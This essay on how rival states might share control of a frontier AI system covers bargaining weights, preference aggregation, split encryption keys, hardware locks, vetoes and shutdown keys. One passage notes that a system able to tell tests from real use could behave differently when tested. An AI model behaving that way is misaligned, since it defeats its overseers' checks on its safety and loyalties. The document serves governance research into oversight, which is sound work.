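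Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple version of such a system. It moved around a simulated frozen lake on behalf of two parties, each of which wanted it to reach a different goal. One party believed that every move would succeed, and the other believed that each move had a 0.2 probability of failing. When the ice was not slippery, the system at first headed for the second party's goal. Each successful move lowered that party's relative weight by a fifth. After eight moves, the weight was about a sixth of its original value, and the system turned towards the other goal. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The party that was certain of success had assigned this zero probability, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

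In the first of these runs, the losing party's own estimate of its future reward stayed high until the system turned, then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise say that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled. A laggard that has closed its own AI programme may have no choice but to accept the result of a bet, whereas a leader that loses may be strong enough to ignore it. If the leader accepts 67% when it wins but refuses to go below 50% when it loses, the laggard should expect 0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 50%, or about 43%, which is worse than a fixed half.

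The leader might also be able to make its own predictions come true. If the event is that its next model will pass some test, the leader can work harder on that model. Critch and Russell leave for later work the case where the parties keep some active control after the system starts.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it doesn't require a laggard to bet against someone better informed. A laggard that expects the leader to know more about AI should move its estimate towards the leader's, and if both settle on 0.8, the weights stay equal whatever happens. A laggard could also pretend to share the leader's beliefs, but the system would then use those beliefs to decide how to serve it, and might serve it badly.

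The theorem does not set the starting weights either. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a system that served only one party would also be Pareto-optimal. He adds that parties may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal to get a higher weight.

### Fixed weights, vetoes and separate systems

Fixed weights would protect the laggard from losing influence because of bad predictions. In the cake example, each party would expect 20 under fixed weights instead of 27. A laggard that doubts its own forecasts, or doubts that the leader would honor the agreement, may consider the protection worth that loss.

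A veto over changes to the system's written principles would protect the laggard in a different way. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The laggard would keep its veto over such a text however badly it predicted the future, but the veto would protect only what the text already contained. A rule that the system must treat both states fairly is of little use if training has taught the system the leader's idea of fairness. Either side could also block an amendment that new circumstances required.

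A veto over whether the system runs is harder to get around by interpretation. Critch and Krueger suggest requiring passwords from several parties before the system will run, or giving each party a physically separate part of it. A shutdown might require every party's agreement, or each party might be able to order one alone. The second option gives a laggard more protection, but also lets it threaten a shutdown to get its way. If the parties shut the system down too often, it wouldn't be worth sharing.

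With separate systems, the parties don't need to agree on values. Critch expects the parties to fall back on separate systems if bargaining fails or becomes too complicated, and fears that this could mean an arms race between states. A laggard's own system would serve only the laggard, but it might be far weaker than the leader's. Critch and Krueger describe a middle course in which two institutions give each other some direct control over how they use a new AI technology. The laggard would then keep its own system and gain some say over the leader's. But the leader would be trading some control of a strong system for some control of a weak one, so it might want something more.

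### How current training combines preferences

Developers already combine conflicting values, usually without negotiating over them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) criticises this method for treating disagreements between raters as errors in measuring a single shared preference, which hides how training resolved them.

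*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out the hidden rule under simplified assumptions. On average, the trained model serves people as well as a lottery that picks a rater for each question and follows that rater's choice. If the leader's raters supplied 70% of the labels on every kind of question and the laggard's supplied 30%, those would be their weights. A laggard bargaining over influence should therefore ask who will rate the answers.

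With fixed weights, such a lottery gives no party a reason to lie about its preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce its average effects, at least very closely. But the lottery doesn't account for how strongly each party feels. Suppose that tracking the laggard's submarines would harm the laggard by 100 and benefit the leader by 1. With weights of 70 and 30, the lottery follows the leader's preference 70% of the time. A weighted sum would favor the laggard, because 0.3 × 100 = 30 is more than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The leader could then reverse that result by claiming that tracking was worth 50 to it, because 0.7 × 50 = 35. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes this kind of strategic reporting as the main issue in work that treats the problem as a game between several parties.

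Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit to how far the lottery can fall short of the best average outcome. They also tested the methods on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In these tests, the lottery lost only a limited part of the possible benefit, because no small group had very strong preferences that a large majority mildly opposed. Two hostile states might well have that kind of disagreement.

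A welfare floor could suit a laggard better than a fixed weight. The system maximises the weighted total but must keep every party above an agreed minimum, in practice by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse under the lottery, ordinary training and the weighted sum than if the system had chosen answers at random. Floors reduced or removed that harm but lowered the average benefit. In the worked example, the laggard could ask for a floor at −15, its expected payoff from racing. The parties could let their weights shift as predictions succeeded or failed, as long as neither party fell below its floor. They would still have to agree on how to measure the laggard's welfare, and the laggard would have a reason to overstate its losses.

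The method also assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors holds power. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to apply a rule for combining preferences from the authority to choose that rule. If the leader could change the rule, a laggard whose values went into the system would have influence only as long as the leader allowed.

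### Checking that the system keeps the agreed weights

Even if both sides agree on the weights, the laggard needs to know that the trained system follows them. Current models have trouble with much simpler priorities. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models that had to serve several users at once. In one test, a chief executive might order a halt to work on new models while an engineer asked to continue, and the model had to follow the user with more authority. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. These tests used explicit rules about rank and access, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could keep to weights such as 70 to 30. Yang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

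A laggard could try to measure the ratio from outside. Suppose the system should side with the laggard on 30% of contested questions. In a test of 1,000 questions, the laggard should win about 300, give or take 15. If it won only 250, it would have good evidence of a breach. But suppose ten of the questions were about military matters and the system sided with the leader on all of them. The laggard would then expect to win 297 instead of 300, and would almost certainly miss the difference. It could test military questions separately, but it would have to guess in advance which subjects mattered.

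The system might also behave differently when it is being tested. Critch and Krueger warn that a system able to tell a test from real use could make safety tests invalid, and the same would apply to tests of its loyalties. The leader could cheat more simply, by showing inspectors the agreed model and secretly using another. The laggard would therefore need to check both which model was running and how it behaved, and repeat these checks after every update.

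Shifting weights make a breach even harder to prove. If the laggard's influence falls from 50% to 33%, the laggard may have lost a fair bet, or the leader may have tampered with the system. To find out, the laggard would need a trustworthy record of both sides' original predictions and of everything the system had observed, some of which the leader might want to keep secret. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a trained system gives each party its agreed weight, so a laggard that accepted such influence would have to rely largely on the leader's word.

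## Whether shared control makes frontier AI less safe

A laggard that cannot tell which goals a shared system follows may ask for something easier to check, such as a key required to run the system or its own copy of the model weights. The leader can object that this would make AI more dangerous, because more people could steal or misuse the model and more governments could delay an urgent decision. How far this objection holds depends on which control right the laggard would get.

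### Six control rights, from least to most risky

The table ranks six rights roughly by the harm that could follow if the laggard misused the right or lost it to a thief.

| Control right | What the laggard gains | What it could spread | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about models and plans | Early warning | Research methods, if briefings go into detail | Only future briefings |
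| Seat on an evaluation body | Evidence about safety, and a say in the tests | Knowledge of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Yes, but evaluators keep what they have learned |
| Veto over deployment | Power to block a release | Almost nothing directly | Yes, by breaking the agreement, unless the hardware enforces it |
| Shutdown key | Power to stop a running system | Almost nothing, though a thief could use the key | Only by replacing the lock or the chips |
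| Compute | Capacity to run or train models | Any model the chips can handle | Yes in the leader's cloud, no once it has delivered the chips |
| Copy of the weights | The model itself, without needing permission | Everything the model can do, with its safeguards removed | No |

A veto or a shutdown key doesn't help the laggard build or run AI, but the laggard might trade it for something that does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove what the chip is computing, or block the computation. Each bloc of states could then issue licences that the other bloc's chips needed to keep running. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this veto rarely, but think it would give laggards leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology. A laggard might consent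 to a model's release only in return for its weights.

The same chips might allow a compromise between renting access and owning a copy. The leader would send its model to the laggard's secure chips, which would run it privately but never release the weights. The laggard could not remove the model's safeguards, but it would be protected from a sudden cut-off because the leader could not take the model back. This arrangement would depend on the chips preventing the weights from being extracted.

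### Dual keys and coded locks in NATO

The United States has shared some control over nuclear weapons with its NATO allies since the 1950s without giving them weapons of their own. The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954. Under a December 1957 plan, the United States kept custody of the weapons assigned to NATO, and only the president could authorise their use, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023).

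*Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) distinguishes positive control, the assurance that you can fire a weapon, from negative control, the assurance that you can stop someone else from firing it. Although more of one means less of the other, U.S. allies wanted both, because they feared both that Washington would abandon them in a war and that it would drag them into a nuclear one. In AI, a copy of the weights gives positive control, while a veto or a shutdown key gives negative control.

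In practice, the early arrangements gave allies more positive control than American law was meant to allow. Britain's Thor missiles needed two keys, one for each country, but a congressman who visited in 1959 found a British officer holding both. In 1960, congressional investigators found West German aircraft on alert with nuclear weapons aboard and German pilots in the cockpits. The only American safeguard was one enlisted man for every one or two planes, with unclear instructions about what to do if a plane took off. Betts finds no sign that this extra control eased European doubts about American protection. It carried the risks of shared control without reassuring anyone, because hardly anyone outside the military knew about it.

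President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The attached study, by his science adviser Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to finish in August 1964. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each harder than the last:

1. stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon
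2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
4. make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to protect well against a disturbed individual and to deter troops from unauthorised use. But a seized weapon would be useless only if it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed such a weapon. He also noted that commanders at any level could hold the code. If the American custodian beside the weapon held it, control would be as loose as before. An AI laggard should likewise ask who can unlock a shared system, as well as how strong its safeguards are.

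In the early 1960s the United States also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships with 200 nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. It would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. PIR Center (2025), a Russian institute, calls the project a serious obstacle in the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the Soviet Union insisted that states without nuclear weapons should have no access to them in any form. The Americans abandoned the fleet but kept the more limited arrangements. According to Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017), the two superpowers worded the treaty to permit these arrangements, although Russia now claims they violate it. China could raise the same objection to an American-led AI project, since it might see any sharing of weights among American allies as proliferation.

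The allies got better information instead. *A nuclear education* describes how American officials gradually realised that some of NATO's main tensions came from how little the allies knew about the American arsenal and the plans for using it. NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, which first met on 6 April 1967. *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* says the United States meant the group to reassure the Europeans and keep them, especially West Germany, from building their own nuclear weapons, while it kept control of decisions about using NATO's.

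Information and consultation were apparently enough for a long time. Betts writes that NATO's non-nuclear members have not made an issue of their lack of control since the 1960s, but he mainly credits this to the permanent American troops in Europe, a settled NATO doctrine and a declining risk of war. Now that allies trust Washington less, the old ideas have returned. *Europe's Nuclear Alternatives* (Sinovets and Vicente, 2025) lists a European multilateral force within NATO among Europe's options, and Betts cites surveys in which up to 76% of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. A rival of the leader in AI starts with less trust than any of these allies, so it is unlikely to settle for a planning group.

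### Splitting the key to a model

The joint AGI project that MacAskill proposes for Forethought would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

The simplest way to do this is to split the decryption key, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six of nine holders, the project uses a curve that takes six points to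 determine.

Suppose each of nine holders has an independent 10% chance of letting a thief in and a separate 10% chance of refusing to use its key when the others want to run the model.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can get the model | Chance that refusals block its use |
|---|---|---|
| Nine full copies | 61% | Almost zero |
| Any five of nine keys | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Any six of nine keys | 0.006% | 0.8% |
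| Any seven of nine keys | 0.0003% | 5% |
| All nine keys | Almost zero | 61% |

On these figures, six of nine is a good compromise. The founders would be about ten thousand times less likely to lose the model than if each had a copy, and they would almost always be able to use it.

The figures depend heavily on the assumption that thefts and refusals are independent across founders, which is doubtful. The founders would probably use the same key-management software and similar chips, so one flaw could expose all their keys. A 2% chance of such a flaw would put the risk of theft at about 2%, more than three hundred times the figure in the table. Five of the founders also share intelligence, so a spy in one country might learn how to get at the others' keys. Founders could also refuse together. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany always acted as a bloc and had a 10% chance of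 refusing, they would block the model about 10% of the time instead of 0.8%.

A split key also protects the model only while it is in storage. To answer a question, an ordinary chip has to multiply the incoming data by the weights, so it needs them in readable form. Once six of the nine founders have unlocked the model, whoever controls the machines might be able to copy it, and could then use the copy without the founders' approval. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied any number of times.

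Some methods let computers run a model without revealing its weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported that each multiplication took more than 1,000 times as long with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times as long with secure multiparty computation. If a whole answer slowed by the same factors, one that normally took a second would take about 17 minutes with the first method and 24 seconds with the second.

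Martic and colleagues proposed splitting the model between two parties, with each holding some of its layers, so that both must take part every time it runs. This adds little overhead, but either party could try to retrain the part it lacks. To test how hard this is, they erased one layer at a time from image-recognition and game-playing models and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. The size of the missing layer made little difference, but its type and position mattered more. A laggard therefore can't judge its protection by the fraction of the model it holds. Networks with shortcuts that carry information past some of their layers were easier to complete. Today's language models have such shortcuts, though the experiments did not include language models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still called for basic demonstrations that model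 splitting could support shared control.

### How secure weights and chips are now

Model weights are hard to protect even inside one company. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that many people end up with access to the weights because training a large model involves many teams. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as necessary. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that models become prime targets once developers connect them to outside networks.

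Foreign intelligence services are much harder to defend against than criminals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites research suggesting that security against the most capable states could take many years to build. Developers' commitments can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors, "and eventually state-level actors", if its models prove dangerously capable. The developer scored 0% for measurable containment standards because it gave no figure that an outsider could check.

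*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights in a few places, perhaps the data centre where it was trained and a few others. Joint projects tend to need more locations. MacAskill would spread data centres across the founders' territory, and concedes that involving more actors could make security harder. Belfield would let licensed companies or agencies in each member state hold the weights of a jointly trained model, but only if the system for transferring them were secure enough.

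A joint project might replace several national ones, each with its own model that could be stolen. If two rivals each face an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance that at least one theft occurs is 19%. If they merge and run one model at one equally secure site, the chance falls to 10%. Shared control can reduce the spread of dangerous models if it persuades laggards to close their own projects, but it increases the spread if they keep those projects and also get copies of the leader's model.

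Only early versions of hardware locks exist. The Future of Life Institute and a partner built a demonstration in which one party leases a model that runs on another's machines. The hardware protects the weights and enforces an off-switch. The demonstration used ordinary Intel processors, and the institute says it is not ready for use because its performance is inadequate and the hardware is still vulnerable to some attacks.

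Aarne and Petrie doubt that the casing around a secure chip could at first withstand an attacker with unlimited access to it, so they suggest random inspections, cameras and power logs. They also suggest that rival blocs each build one layer of the casing, so that neither has to trust the other's work, and that a random one in every thousand finished chips be tested. This test would have a 63% chance of catching at least one sabotaged chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. It therefore guards better against secret training, which takes many chips, than against theft of a trained model, which may take a single compromised chip. Aarne and Petrie would make such theft harder by distributing chips at random, so that a saboteur could not count on receiving the right ones.

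This evidence gives a leader good reason to keep its best model weights off a rival's territory, even inside secure chips, but little reason to deny the rival a veto over releases or a place among the evaluators.

### Vetoes on releases and vetoes on repairs

A second party with a veto can catch mistakes that the developer misses or prefers to ignore. If the leader and the laggard each overlook 20% of dangerous releases, and their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. If each also objects to 20% of safe releases, together they will hold up 36% of those. Those delays would be expensive for a company, but they could be well worth it for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

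Repairs are different because a dangerous system may already be running. Suppose a flaw needs fixing within a day, and each of nine governments independently has a 90% chance of answering in time. If all nine must agree, they will miss the deadline 61% of the time. If six are enough, they will miss it 0.8% of the time. By contrast, Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026 within hours of an American order.

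Unanimity can also favour either caution or recklessness. Requiring everyone's consent to release a model lets the most cautious party block the release, but requiring it for a new safety rule lets the most reckless party block the rule. Aarne and Petrie see this latter problem in a scheme where several major states must all sign any change to the rules built into AI chips. A possible solution they mention is to start the chips with very strict rules that later updates can only relax. A laggard's veto could then only keep restrictions in place, but nobody could add one after discovering a new danger.

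In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. If the states could not agree on a replacement, every chip would shut down, so any one state could demand concessions in exchange for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But if extending them required too few signatures, some states might secretly extend weak rules for themselves after agreeing to stronger ones.

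A veto over security repairs is the most dangerous kind. If a state discovers how to bypass the locks on many chips and can also block the update that would fix the flaw, it can free its own chips while everyone else's stay restricted. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

Most of these problems come from applying one voting rule to every decision. The parties could allow any one party to postpone a new release for a limited time, but require several signatures to loosen a safeguard. One or two signatures could be enough to install an urgent repair or restore an earlier version, with the other parties reviewing the change afterwards. A leader might disguise an ordinary upgrade as a repair, so the others would need to be able to reverse it.

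MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If any one of them could stop the system, and each independently had a 10% chance of doing so by mistake, under duress or after a theft, there would be a 61% chance of an unnecessary shutdown. That might be tolerable for a research system but not for one that runs hospitals. Aarne and Petrie consider limiting vetoes to chips used for AI research, so that chips running existing services could keep operating. They also describe licences that any one of several major states could renew, so a country's chips would switch off only if all of those states refused to renew the licences. This would protect users from a single hostile government, but a state behind in the race could not stop the leader on its own.

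### What a payout can buy

Sharing wealth may not avoid these problems, even though money comes without keys, secrets or votes, because a laggard can spend it on chips and researchers. According to Dennis and colleagues, the compute used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and Google spent $191 million on compute for Gemini Ultra. A $5 billion payout would have covered the compute for GPT-4 64 times or for Gemini Ultra 26 times. The best models now cost far more to train, but a state can do damage without the best model.

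Restricting how the laggard spends the money may not stop it from spending more on AI. Suppose a government planned to spend $10 billion on hospitals and $2 billion on AI, and then received $5 billion for hospitals only. It could cut its own hospital spending by $5 billion and raise its AI budget to $7 billion. The hospitals would still get $10 billion, and records would correctly show that the $5 billion was spent on them.

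Money is less useful to a state that cannot buy advanced chips, though it can still pay for engineers, electricity and a domestic chip industry. The leader could pay in small instalments or in goods such as medicines, but the laggard would then have to trust it for longer. Inspecting the laggard's data centres would be a better safeguard than auditing its budget. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. A large payout to a rival therefore needs much the same inspections as a deal that shares control. On its own, the payout may spread more capability than a veto would, just as civilian reactors sometimes helped spread the ability to build nuclear weapons.

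### Leaving control with one party

A payout also leaves the leading country in sole control of its AI. Its government might use that control to entrench itself at home or coerce other countries, and nobody outside the country could stop it from releasing an unsafe model. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country.

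MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one democracy acting alone. First, each member would demand checks on the others for fear of losing power to them. Second, few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. These reasons are weaker if one member can make most decisions alone, as the United States could in his plan. Those who share control can also abuse their power over others. Aarne and Petrie warn that a voting majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They suggest guaranteeing every user a basic amount of computing that no vote could take away.

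Suppose, for illustration, that sole control carries a 5% chance of serious abuse and joint control a 1% chance, and that a theft of the weights would do as much harm as abuse. Joint control is then safer if it adds less than four percentage points to the risk of theft. Vetoes and seats on an evaluation body would add very little to that risk. But if every site has a 10% chance of losing the weights, keeping nine full copies instead of one would add 51 points, and even a second site would add nine. On these figures, the parties should share the keys but run the model in one place. The host country could then try to seize the data centre, and the other members would have to rely on their kill switches to stop it.
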